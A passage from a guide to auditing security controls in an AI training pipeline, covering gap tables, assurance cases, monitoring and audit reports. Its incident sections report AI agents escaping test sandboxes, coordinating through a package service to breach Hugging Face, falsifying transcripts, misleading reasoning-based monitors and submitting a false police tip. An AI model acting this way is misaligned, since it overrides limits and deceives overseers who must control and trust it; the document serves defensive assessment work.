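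In its outline, NIST assumes that an organisation has implemented the moderate baseline, a standard set of SP 800-53 controls. Assessors should question this assumption, and NIST has asked reviewers for alternatives to it. The incomplete sample list for predictive AI includes a requirement to prevent exfiltration (the removal of data) but omits the network boundary control that this requirement extends. A company that worked only from such a list could test the exfiltration requirement without ever testing the boundary control.

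OWASP's guide, the AI Exchange, is particularly useful to a company that already has an ISO 27001 certificate. For many controls, OWASP notes how far ISO 27002, the companion list of controls, covers the same ground. It says ISO 27002 only partly covers keeping sensitive data in separate areas, because the ISO control is written for sensitive data in the live system. It says ISO 27002 does not yet cover hiding data and weights, even during use, from the engineers who work with them. The example company could go through these notes in an afternoon and list what its certificate leaves out. A note of full coverage means that the standard's wording is adequate, and is not evidence about the company's own practice.

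MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue from the US non-profit MITRE, lists methods of attacking AI systems. In September 2025 it held 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies, but only 26 mitigations (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025), so it is better for finding threats the company has overlooked than for choosing controls. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with 16 companies helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and that MITRE now releases updates monthly. The assessor should note which release she used, because her list will soon be out of date.

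None of these catalogues focuses on the buildings and machines where training runs. NIST's draft SP 800-239, open for comment until 25 September, analyses threats and security gaps in AI data centres. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* notes that NIST divides responsibility among the operator, the tenants and the model's owner, but covers the operator's duties in more detail. If the example company rents its cluster, another firm is responsible for some of the controls it needs, and the company has to ask that firm for evidence.

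### A coverage table for the example company

The assessor can now map the pipeline stages against the main threats. In the table below, "tested" means someone has tested a control against that threat at that stage in the past six months. "Untested" means a control exists but nobody has evidence that it works there. "Empty" means there is no control.

| Stage | Theft of data or weights | Poisoning or tampering | Malicious outside software | A model acting outside its limits |
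|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Empty | Tested (dataset approval) | Empty | Empty |
| Preparation | Empty | Untested (dataset approval) | Empty | Empty |
| Training | Tested (weight access limits) | Tested, failed (change approval) | Empty | Empty |
| Evaluation | Untested (weight access limits) | Empty | Empty | Tested (isolation) |
| Storage | Tested (weight access limits) | Empty | Empty | Untested (weight access limits) |
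| Release | Untested (weight access limits) | Tested (model signing) | Empty | Empty |

Five sensible controls leave 14 of the 24 cells empty. In the training row, the launch program failed by accepting settings that nobody had approved. The company has no control against malicious outside software, which attackers used to reach LiteLLM in March.

The assessor should keep the cell for models exceeding their limits during data collection until somebody shows that no AI agent has access at that stage. The company's engineers may want to cross out some cells, including this one, and they might argue that no model is running during data collection. But the cell matters if an AI agent writes the collection scripts and can run them.

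Security teams often colour such tables green and red. In *Beyond the Heatmap*, Feffer (2026) questions what "covered" means in tables that show coverage of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. A detection rule labelled with a technique may not detect it reliably, or may miss some ways of performing it.

The example company's table has the same weakness. The table marks dataset approval as tested at collection because the intake system caught a file from its list of known malicious files. That system would almost certainly miss 250 poisoned documents scattered among 260 million. The assessor should therefore record what each test consisted of and split the cell in two, marking known malicious files as tested and leaving hidden poisoning empty.

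A review that starts from controls instead of threats can also miss a threat that no control covers. RAND's lifecycle guide lists six controls for the evaluation stage and the threats each one reduces, but model theft is not listed for any of them. The weights still have to be on the test machines, or accessible from them, while an evaluation runs. A company that checked off all six controls might not notice that none was listed as reducing model theft.

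The table also omits anything that nobody thought to list. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends that, in principle, developers protect every stage from data to post-training, including auxiliary classifier models and the model's design as well as its weights. The example company's table has no row for its reward model or its backups. One way to find missing rows is to go through the cloud provider's bill, which lists every storage area the company pays for, and ask what each one holds.

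### Ranking the gaps

The company cannot close every gap at once, so it ranks them by how much harm each could do and how easily somebody could exploit it.

| Gap | Consequence | Ease of exploitation | Basis for the rating of ease |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control over outside software on the cluster | High, since the software can read data and weights | High | Attackers did this to other companies in 2026. |
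| Engineers can alter a run's settings at launch | High, since one altered run can plant a backdoor | High for staff, lower for outsiders | The assessor did it herself. |
| Untested limits on weights at evaluation | Very high, since nobody can recall a stolen copy | Unknown | Guesswork |
| No check on stored checkpoints for alteration | High, since a small edit can change behaviour | Low to medium | Published research |

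Some reasoning supports the consequence ratings. *AI Security Priorities* warns that a thief could strip the safeguards from a stolen model and distribute it widely, and that theft could erase years of technological advantage. Poisoning is usually easier to recover from because the company can withdraw the model and retrain it, although Booth and colleagues advise counting the time and expense of rebuilding. However, the harm from a theft depends on what the model can do, which nobody knows yet for a model still in training.

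Ease is harder to judge. MITRE ATLAS grades each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realized, based on the evidence for it. Feasible means that someone has shown it to work in a research setting, and realized means that attackers have used it. The grades help, but they measure how much is known about a technique, not how easy it is, so an easy attack that victims never notice could remain at "feasible" for years.

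The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. Suppose ten developers had each held valuable weights for three years without a known theft. By the formula for clean samples, those 30 company-years would rule out, at 95% confidence, only yearly theft rates above 9.5% per company. If victims notice and report only half of all thefts, the limit doubles to 19%. The lack of known thefts is therefore consistent with either a negligible risk or a serious one.

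Some companies turn their ratings into scores from 1 to 5 and multiply them. Outside software might get 4 for consequence and 4 for ease, for a product of 16. Weights on the evaluation machines might get 5 for consequence and a guessed 2 for ease, for a product of 10. If the guess were 4, the product would be 20 and the weights would rank above the software. The company has no evidence favouring 2 over 4, so multiplying the scores only hides the guess.

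It is better to look for rankings that hold under any reasonable guess. Someone has already exploited outside software, and the assessor has exploited the launch program, so both belong near the top. The ranking of the limits at evaluation depends on an unknown, which an assessor could investigate in an hour by trying to read a dummy weights file from a test machine.

### An argument that the weights have not been copied out

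Even if the company fills every cell and every control passes, its board will still want to know whether the weights have been copied out, and no single test can show that. An assurance case is a written argument that uses evidence to support an overall claim, such as that the weights have not been copied out. The GSN standard for diagramming these arguments defines an assurance case as "a reasoned and compelling argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system will operate as intended in a defined environment. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025), which quotes this definition, describes how writers break each claim into smaller ones until they can attach evidence, such as test results or monitoring reports.

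The claim first needs limits. For the example company it could be: "Nobody copied the weights of our current model, or any checkpoint of it, out of our systems between 1 January and 30 June." It depends on at least these premises:

| Premise | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The company knows every place that held the files. | An inventory that the assessor checked against the cloud provider's bill |
| Only listed accounts could read them there. | Refusal tests, and a log of every permission change |
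| The log recorded every read. | Hourly test reads, and a comparison with the cluster's job history |
| Only the rightful owners used the listed accounts. | Login records, which would look normal if a thief had a valid key |
| The owners did not take copies out. | None |
| Nobody could get the weights without reading the files, for instance from a machine's memory or a removed disk. | None |

The tests of access limits don't cover the last two premises. The fifth is particularly weak at a large developer. Google DeepMind's researchers note that many teams work on collecting data and training, so many people have access to the weights. Linwei Ding's case at Google showed that someone with permission can still steal, so checking the access log isn't enough to establish this premise.

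The company can find other evidence for part of this premise. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes, and the network equipment shows that only 300 gigabytes left the storage area in the six months. Then nobody sent out a complete copy that way, even one compressed from 16 bits per number to 4, which would still take up 500 gigabytes. Someone could still have stolen part of the weights, or a disk, and the measurement helps only if every machine that held the weights was inside the measured area.

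The claim can also be worded too narrowly. The October guidance singles out two dangers from AI agents: copying model weights and running unmonitored inference (using a model where nobody is watching). If an agent secretly ran a second instance on the company's own cluster, the claim about copying would still be true, but the board would probably want to know.

### When controls fail together

Suppose the argument needs five controls to hold for the whole period, and each has a 95% chance of doing so. If their failures are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, which leaves nearly a one-in-four chance that the argument fails. For a 95% chance overall, each control would need to be about 99% reliable.

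If the failures are not independent, the figure can be anywhere from 75%, when no two controls fail in the same period, to 95%, when they always fail together. These percentages describe the controls, not how confident an assessor can be after a clean sample.

Controls that back each other up protect less when they can fail from the same cause. Suppose a thief has to get past both the access limits and a filter on outgoing traffic, and each fails 5% of the time. If the failures are independent, both controls fail together 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05). But if one administrator account governs both, whoever takes over that account can switch off both. In the worst case, where every failure comes from that account, they fail together 5% of the time, which is 20 times as often.

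Engineers call this common-cause failure, where one event defeats several protections at once. If each layer's 5% chance of failure includes just a 1% chance that somebody takes over the shared account, both layers fail together about 1.2% of the time, more than four times the rate for independent layers.

The leaked master key was the common cause in LiteLLM's October breach. Controls can also depend on the same login service, software library, supplier or mistaken belief, as when Anthropic and its supplier both thought the test machines were offline. A company that counts its layers of security without looking for what they share will overestimate its protection.

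An assessor can look for common causes of failure by listing, for each pair of controls, every account, program, supplier and person that both depend on. Permissions are the quickest place to start. If the exported permissions for the access limits and the traffic filter list the same three administrators, the company has only one layer of protection against those three people and anyone who steals their credentials. The company can separate the two controls by giving the filter to a different team with different accounts. The assessor should check the evidence in the same way. If the access log and the traffic figures pass through one logging service, a fault there can remove the support for two premises of the assurance case at once.

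### Whether assurance cases only persuade

A sceptic can object that assurance cases persuade by their form. The people who write them usually want a particular conclusion. A diagram with a document attached to every claim looks complete, and a reader who checks each document may never ask which claims are missing. The example company could impress its board by presenting its first three premises with many logs and test results and leaving out the last two. Even the GSN definition requires a "compelling" argument, which is not necessarily a correct one.

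Defenders can reply that having no written case is worse, because the board then receives a list of five passing controls and infers that the weights are safe. That inference has the same missing premises, but nobody can point to them because they aren't written down. A written case at least gives critics something to challenge, such as the two "None" entries in the table above.

The reply is right about lists of passing controls, but it only holds if someone criticizes the case. If the only readers are people who want to approve the model, a case may well do more harm than a list, because it makes the same conclusion look better supported. The company can guard against this by requiring every case to list the premises that lack evidence, and by paying someone who did not write the case to argue for the opposite conclusion.

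For the example company, that person would have a week to write the strongest case that the weights have been copied out. She might begin with the evaluation machines, where nobody has tested the limits, and find that each evaluation leaves a full copy of the weights on a local disk that the inventory omits. This would disprove the first premise, though it would not show that anyone took a copy. The company would have to check those disks before repeating the claim.

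## Monitoring controls and repairing those that fail

The example company's claim that nobody copied its weights covers only the period up to 30 June, because its evidence stops there. In July an engineer may add a storage folder, or an administrator may suspend a rule for a weekend, and a test result from June may no longer be true. Every test result needs a date because of such changes, which are called drift.

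A control can drift even if nobody changes it. For example, a research team might start saving checkpoints to a new storage system that the existing limits on access to weights do not cover. The threat can also change, since a test environment that contained every model in February may not contain a more capable one in July. In its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI traced accidental security gaps to human error, several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, and people who did not know that a system mattered for security. The company wrote that "it is not enough to establish security guarantees and invariants once."

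The assessor should record with each result the date, the version of the settings she tested, and the changes that would invalidate the result. For test-environment isolation, those changes might include a new supplier, a new service that the machines can reach, or a more capable model. She should test again when one of these changes happens or after a fixed interval, whichever comes first.

### How long a failure goes unnoticed

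If tests are T days apart and a control is equally likely to break at any point between them, the failure goes unnoticed for T/2 days on average and T days at most, assuming the control stays broken until the next test finds it.

| Tests | Average time unnoticed | Longest time unnoticed | Chance of catching a nine-day failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | About six months | One year | 2.5% |
| Monthly | 15 days | 30 days | 30% |
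| Weekly | 3.5 days | 7 days | 100% |
| Daily | 12 hours | 24 hours | 100% |

The last column is for failures that end by themselves, such as when the example company's weights folder was open to all staff for nine days in May. A test would have found that failure only if it was run during those nine days.

If a monthly test always detects a failed control, the average delay before detection is 15 days. If the test misses the failure half the time, the average delay rises to 45 days, because the broken control passes one test on average before another catches it.

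It also assumes that the timing of the failure is unrelated to the test schedule. An insider who knows that tests run on the first of the month can open a folder on the second and close it on the 28th. Testing at completely random moments, once a month on average, removes this advantage but doubles the average delay to a month, because some gaps between tests will be long. Choosing one random moment within each calendar month is a good compromise, with an average delay of about 17.5 days.

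Even a daily test will usually discover a theft too late to stop it. Copying a two-terabyte weights file over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about four and a half hours. The company therefore needs a control that blocks the copy as it starts, and the daily test should check that this control works.

### Comparing the recorded state with the actual one

Nobody can inspect hundreds of settings by hand every day, so frequent testing depends on software. NIST's Interagency Report 8011, a series that began in 2017, describes a way to automate control assessments. The organisation records the desired state, a machine-readable list of how each item should be set. A program collects the actual state from the systems and compares the two. NIST calls each comparison a defect check, and any difference is a defect that somebody has to resolve.

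At the example company, the desired state might list 23 accounts that can read the weights. One night the program exports the permissions and finds 24. The company needs to find out whether somebody added an account without approval, or somebody approved it and forgot to update the list.

| Control | What a program can compare | What it cannot judge |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset approval | Hashes of the data each job loaded, against the approved hashes | Whether the reviewer looked carefully |
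| Change approval | The code server's rule and its administrators, against the specification | Whether approvers read the changes |
| Model signing | The release system's settings, and the hashes of stored models against the signed ones | Whether the signed model has a backdoor |
| Weight access limits | Every permission on every folder that holds weights, against the list | Whether a listed person is stealing |
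| Test-environment isolation | Network rules and reachable services, against the plan | Whether a permitted service offers a way out |

If an engineer who opens up access to a folder can also edit the list of desired settings to match, the monitoring program will report nothing. Changes to the list therefore need the same two approvals as changes to training code. The program should also start from the cloud provider's inventory and flag anything missing from the list, because otherwise it would never check unlisted copies of the weights on the evaluation machines.

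A comparison of this kind mainly tests whether controls were implemented as planned. It would have suited Anthropic's evaluations, where machines that were supposed to be offline were online, but it would probably have missed the weakness in OpenAI's, which was the planned connection to a package service. Finding a weakness in the plan requires trying to get out of the environment, and OpenAI is now adding automated probers that regularly do this.

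### Checking the monitor

A monitor that has stopped running can look the same as one that has found nothing wrong, because neither raises alerts. After each run, the monitor should therefore send a message with the time and the number of items it checked, and a separate system should raise an alarm if the message is late. If the monitor checks 412 items on Monday and 290 on Tuesday, somebody has to find out why the other 122 were not checked. NIST's series includes similar checks for devices that have stopped reporting and for data that is out of date or incomplete.

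An assessor can test the rest of the process by planting a fault, such as an extra permission on a dummy folder, and timing the response. A prompt alert is of little use if the recipient ignores it, and people learn to ignore alerts after false alarms. If the program checks 2,000 settings a day and wrongly flags 0.5% of them, staff get ten false alarms a day. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar problem with the company's model training environments, where reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

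Intruders can also attack the monitor. On 19 July, AI agents in OpenAI's research systems read 956 stored secrets, including sensor credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. The example company should keep its monitor's credentials where the monitored machines cannot reach them.

Some monitors are models that read another model's written reasoning, which can mislead them. Anthropic replayed its incidents through new monitors of this type, which review transcripts after the event. The monitors missed the most serious incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, because they accepted the model's written reasoning that its environment was simulated. Separate monitors that block actions live reliably caught the behaviour. Traffic records from network equipment would be a useful addition because they do not depend on the model's account of its actions.

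### Test environments that were not isolated

Anthropic did not test the claim that its test machines had no internet access. It monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. After OpenAI's disclosure prompted a review, Anthropic found the first three incidents in a day, according to its July report. Evidence of the earliest had been in its files for about three months.

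A fourth incident, from January, took longer to find because the first review had relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts from machines that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found all four known incidents and no others as severe. Finding all four is encouraging, but by the formula for planted faults, the search could still miss up to 53% of such cases.

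OpenAI relied on two assumptions that turned out to be false. Its first disclosure described the test environment as "highly isolated", with network access limited to installing software packages through an internal service, which assumed that nobody could use the service to reach anything else. OpenAI also assumed that agents in separate test runs could not communicate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the package service, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR's understanding is that the service was never designed to keep its users' activity separate. An assessor could have tested the second assumption in minutes by leaving a harmless entry from one sandbox and looking for it from another.

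OpenAI had several warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the network, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the package service crashed, responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) covers these early signs.

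OpenAI did not link its models to the intrusion at Hugging Face until after Hugging Face had published an account of it on 16 July. An alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems. The next day responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved, and the two companies worked out that they were investigating the same events. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

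METR's review provides good evidence about what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but no evidence that the isolation now works, because OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs were outside its scope. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research had six days on site, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

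They also found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agent had falsified small parts to make it look as though it had run a different command. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two findings may concern different records. Either way, an assessor should not rely on a transcript alone if the agent could have altered it.

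Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, according to a CNN report on Meta in August and an Indian Express report on Google in September. The UK AI Security Institute reported another case on 4 August, in which Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions online. Isolation tests would not have helped in that case because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

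### The false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes more problems, found in tests where models were allowed online. Models submitted sensitive forms on real websites, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

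In one case, an automated process had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, claiming that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The site had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators, and the police had not known about it until then, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable".

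The untested assumption was that the instructions would keep the model from doing harm on live sites. They barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but Anthropic acknowledged in a passage quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* that they "did not rule out form submissions". That is a fault of design, and better instructions would help with it. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes another evaluation, in which the same model had instructions to stop before the final submission but submitted the form several times anyway, expecting another confirmation page. Better instructions would not help with that problem.

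Anthropic stopped the automated process when it found the tip, and later cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, access will stay off until the company can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. Anthropic had to drop some public evaluations or move them offline as a result, but an assessor can test whether a machine is offline far more easily than whether a model will follow an instruction on every website.

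The company also tried its new detection and blocking tools on the reported cases, and the tools blocked every one. A repair has to pass this test, but passing is fairly weak evidence that the repair works, because the developers already knew the cases. The same weakness applies to OpenAI's statement that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

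### The repair cycle

The assessor found in July that the example company's cluster would start a training run with settings nobody had approved. A full repair would go like this:

1. **Record.** She writes down what failed, when, and how to reproduce it, before anyone changes the system.
2. **Contain.** The head of research blocks launches that override the approved settings, and an engineer searches for earlier runs that did so.
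3. **Find the cause.** The launch program checks the approved file first and reads the overrides afterwards. Nobody had reviewed the program when the company extended its approval rule to settings.
4. **Fix.** An engineer makes the program check the final, combined settings.
5. **Retest.** The assessor repeats her original attempt on the real cluster, from the same kind of account, and then tries some variations.
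6. **Look elsewhere.** She tries every other way of starting a job, such as the script that restarts a run after a crash.
7. **Close.** Somebody other than the engineer who made the fix reviews the evidence, closes the record and sets a date for the next test.

OpenAI's repair of its package service in early July failed within two days. Responders took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They removed a shared credential, blocked the vulnerable paths and restricted the requests that agents could make. The rebuilt service came online early on 6 July, and three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed that day. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July, agents reached the internet through the service again, and then exploited a different, previously unknown flaw in it.

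The repair fixed the flaw responders had found, but they did not test the broader claim that agents could not use the service to get out. A realistic retest would have needed the same models, long running times and the same tasks. The evaluation had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents working on solvable tasks would have had less reason to look for a way out, so a retest with easy tasks could have passed.

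Under Anthropic's new rules, outside testers should verify the isolation before every evaluation, have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that each challenge can be solved. The rules also replace the prompt wording "You do not have internet access," which was an untested claim, with "You should not access the internet," which is still a sensible instruction if the isolation fails.

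Finding the cause can take more than one attempt. In July Anthropic concluded, largely from the models' written reasoning, that they had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis alone. By then its researchers had rerun parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. Claude Mythos 5 continued its attack when the signs of a real system were clearer, and stopped only when they were unambiguous. Closing the open connection was still the right way to restore the isolation, but it could not correct the model's behaviour.

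A company can also complete a repair properly and still leave another system exposed. In April Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its security and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic wrote in August that this work had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

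### Measuring improvement

Three figures can show whether monitoring and repair are improving: the time to detect a failure, the time to repair it, and the share of repaired failures that recur. People can manipulate all three, sometimes without intending to deceive.

The time to detect an incident depends on the starting point used to measure it. At OpenAI, responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July. But agents had regained internet access 11 days before that alert, and an internal team had seen forbidden access about eight weeks before it. A manager could report any of these figures for the same incident. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity comes to light. This target is useful, but it excludes any time before a monitor notices the activity.

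The average also makes companies look worse for searching thoroughly. Suppose the example company detects five failures after one, two, two, three and four days, an average of 2.4 days. If it then searches old records and finds a sixth that lasted 200 days, the average rises to about 35 days. Reporting the median and the longest delay separately helps. Planted faults also help, because the assessor knows exactly when each one began.

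Measuring time to repair rewards staff for rushing. OpenAI had its rebuilt package service online five and a half hours after it opened a security incident on 5 July, which would score very well on this measure. Staff can also shorten the figure by closing a record when somebody promises a fix, or by reclassifying a failure as an accepted risk. A repair should count as complete only when the control passes its retest.

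Counting repeat failures is the best way to catch hasty repairs, but the count depends on what "the same failure" means. The July flaws in OpenAI's package service were different, but the isolation failed both times, so a count by control would show a repeat and a count by flaw would not. The company should count by control. It should also be careful with small numbers, since eight repairs with no repeat failure are consistent with a repeat rate of up to 31%.

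### Whether maturity models help

A maturity model grades how well an organisation manages an activity, usually on a scale of about five levels. The inspectors general who review US federal agencies' information security use one that runs from "ad hoc", where staff improvise, to "optimized". An agency's programme generally has to reach the fourth level, where the agency measures its own performance, to count as effective.

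The best evidence for such models comes from ordinary software development. Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000), in *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort in Software Product Development*, studied 30 products from one large company. Higher maturity was associated with better quality, and the savings from better quality outweighed the extra work. But the study covered only one company and measured product defects that nobody was trying to exploit. Nobody appears to have published comparable evidence that AI developers with higher grades suffer fewer security failures.

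There is still a reasonable case for using a maturity model. OpenAI's early alerts reached people, but the on-call staff let the evaluation continue, and the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand that agents were communicating. OpenAI's plan now includes defining who may stop an evaluation and which behaviour requires escalation, and a maturity review might have prompted OpenAI to consider both earlier.

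However, a grade describes the process, so it can be high while a control is broken. Before July, OpenAI had monitoring tools, on-call responders and an incident procedure, and a typical review would give credit for all three. Anthropic's security programme had strict completion criteria but did not cover the evaluations that failed. Grades are also easy to inflate, because reviewers often rely on documents and interviews.

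The example company could test whether its grades are useful by having an assessor plant the same 20 harmless faults in each team's systems and compare the teams' detection times with their grades. If teams with high grades were no faster, the company would do better to put its grading effort into more frequent tests.

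## What audit reports and certificates state

Most customers, insurers and regulators see an audit report or a certificate, not the example company's test results or repair records. In these documents, an outside firm gives its conclusions about some of the company's controls. A badge on a website leaves out details that readers need to judge how much they can infer from those conclusions.

### The parts of an assurance report

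A SOC 2 report starts from a written assertion by the company's managers that its controls gave reasonable assurance of meeting its "service commitments and system requirements". Mango, which sells practice-management software to accountants, dated its assertion 26 January 2026, two months after the period it covered had ended (Mango, 2026). Service commitments are mostly promises to customers, so if the example company has promised its customers privacy and uptime but nothing about its weights, the assertion may not cover weight theft.

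An auditor judges the claim against a set of criteria. SOC 2 uses the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria, which have five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is required. According to the AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020), criteria from a body that the AICPA's council has designated count as suitable by definition. That status comes from a procedure that includes public comment, so it doesn't show that the criteria suit the training of AI models.

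The scope is the system that the auditor examined, which is rarely the whole company. The report of CDCK (2026), the company that makes the Discourse forum software, covers the hosted version of that software in only one category, security.

The period can be short. CDCK's report covers twelve months, but the travel company ATPI (2025) published a Type II report covering only December 2024 to February 2025. A December-to-February report on the example company would have missed the nine days in May when all staff could open the weights folder. The end date matters too. CDCK's period ended on 31 May 2026, so a customer who reads the report in December has no audited information about the past six months. Companies often fill such a gap with a bridge letter, in which managers state that nothing important has changed, but no auditor checks the letter.

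The opinion is the auditor's conclusion. An unqualified opinion means she agrees with the claim in all material respects, meaning any faults are too small to affect a reader's decisions. A qualified opinion means she agrees except on a stated matter, and an adverse one means she disagrees. If she couldn't get enough evidence, she gives no opinion and explains why. IBM (2025) published an unqualified opinion on its public cloud platform for May to October 2025, in which the auditor warned that changing conditions may make the controls inadequate.

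Exceptions are deviations the auditor found in testing, and a report with an unqualified opinion can still list them. For example, if one of 45 sampled changes lacked a second approval, the auditor may decide that another control covered the risk. The reader can still calculate that up to 8.4% of all changes could have the same fault, at 90% confidence.

These details are easy to miss because of where they appear. QuesTek's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 2)* (2026) begins with the auditor's opinion, followed by management's assertion on page 6, the system description on page 9, and the controls and tests from page 26. A SOC 3 report, the public summary version, leaves out the tests and their results.

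### Reasonable and limited assurance

Auditors offer two levels of assurance, which require different amounts of work. For reasonable assurance, an auditor collects enough evidence to state a positive opinion, such as that the controls were effective. For limited assurance, the auditor mostly asks questions and looks for figures that don't fit, then reports only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the claim is wrong. American accountants call the first an examination and the second a review. SOC 2 reports come from examinations.

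Auditors use similar wording in finance. The Legal 500's *PCAOB Proposes Update Rules Related To Auditor Comfort Letters* (2026) describes letters in which auditors tell the underwriters of a share sale that nothing has come to their attention suggesting, for example, a rise in long-term debt. Such a statement can be true even if the auditor barely looked, so its value depends on the work the auditor did.

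At the example company, an assessor seeking reasonable assurance about access to weights would run refusal tests and check the access log herself. For limited assurance, she might interview the storage manager and check whether the number of monthly reads looks normal. The second approach would probably miss nine days of open permissions.

Reasonable assurance in a SOC 2 report involves two layers of uncertainty. In a report on OneTrust, a maker of compliance software, the auditors say they sought reasonable assurance about whether the controls gave reasonable assurance of meeting the company's commitments. The term has no official number in either use. If it meant 95% in both, the chance that the auditors were right and the company met its commitments would be about 90%.

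In February the AICPA announced proposed changes to its standards for examinations and reviews, partly because clients increasingly want opinions on subjects other than financial statements, such as sustainability (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Public Comment on Proposed Updates to Attestation Standards*).

### What each document supports

| Document | Subject | Time covered | What it can support about the example company's pipeline |
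|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | Design of the controls in one named system | One date | On that date, the company had a suitable approval rule for the code in scope. |
| SOC 2 Type II | Design and operation of those controls | A stated period, often three to twelve months | People followed the approval rule throughout the period, within the error of the auditor's tests. |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | The company's system for managing information security | Usually a three-year certificate with yearly check-ups | The company assesses its security risks and reviews its own controls. |
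| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company's system for managing AI | The same | The company has a procedure for assessing AI risks and for recording where its data came from. |
| AIUC-1 | One AI agent or agent system | A yearly audit with quarterly retests | The agent coped with the test attacks. |

Only the Type II report describes individual tests of how controls worked over a period. Its value for assessing the machine learning pipeline depends on whether the system named in the report includes any part of that pipeline.

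An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is one or two pages long and contains no test results. It states the scope of the certification and refers to a Statement of Applicability, in which the company lists the security controls it uses and gives reasons for leaving others out. Customers can ask for this statement. Because the standard is about managing risk, a company can keep its certificate with a weak control if it has identified the weakness and decided what to do about it. A customer cannot tell from the certificate whether the limits on model weights worked in a given month.

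ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to AI. The example company could use it to show that somebody is responsible for deciding which datasets are acceptable and that the company follows a written procedure, but not that last spring's data had not been poisoned. The British Standards Institution (BSI), a certification body, also sells assessments of individual products, as Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* explains. One scheme, announced in October, examines how a developer controls the risks of a particular AI product or model, which is closer to the pipeline than a certificate for the whole organisation.

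*What boards should demand from AI* (Legara, 2026) explains that ISO/IEC 42006 sets out the competence and rigour required of bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. ISO published the standard in July 2025. A customer can ask whether the firm that issued an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is accredited, meaning that an independent national body has checked its competence. Accreditation makes the certificate more credible but does not widen what it covers.

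### AIUC-1 and its quarterly retests

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also insures AI agents, launched the AIUC-1 standard in 2025. According to Schellman (2026), the first outside firm to audit against the standard, AIUC runs thousands of adversarial scenarios against an agent and issues the certificate, while the outside firm collects the audit evidence. Sensiba (2026), another audit firm, says the auditor reviews production code, configuration and logs. Before it was fully accredited, Sensiba had to carry out an audit while AIUC observed.

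The quarterly retests can catch new weaknesses sooner than a yearly audit. A weakness that the tests can detect would go unnoticed for about six weeks on average and three months at most. But the retests cover only the agent's behaviour, so a lapse in an operational control could last until the next annual audit.

*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the company decides what counts as one and which agent to submit. The example company could certify its customer-service agent and leave out the coding agent that edits its training scripts. The coding-agent requirements that AIUC added in July would then have no effect on the pipeline.

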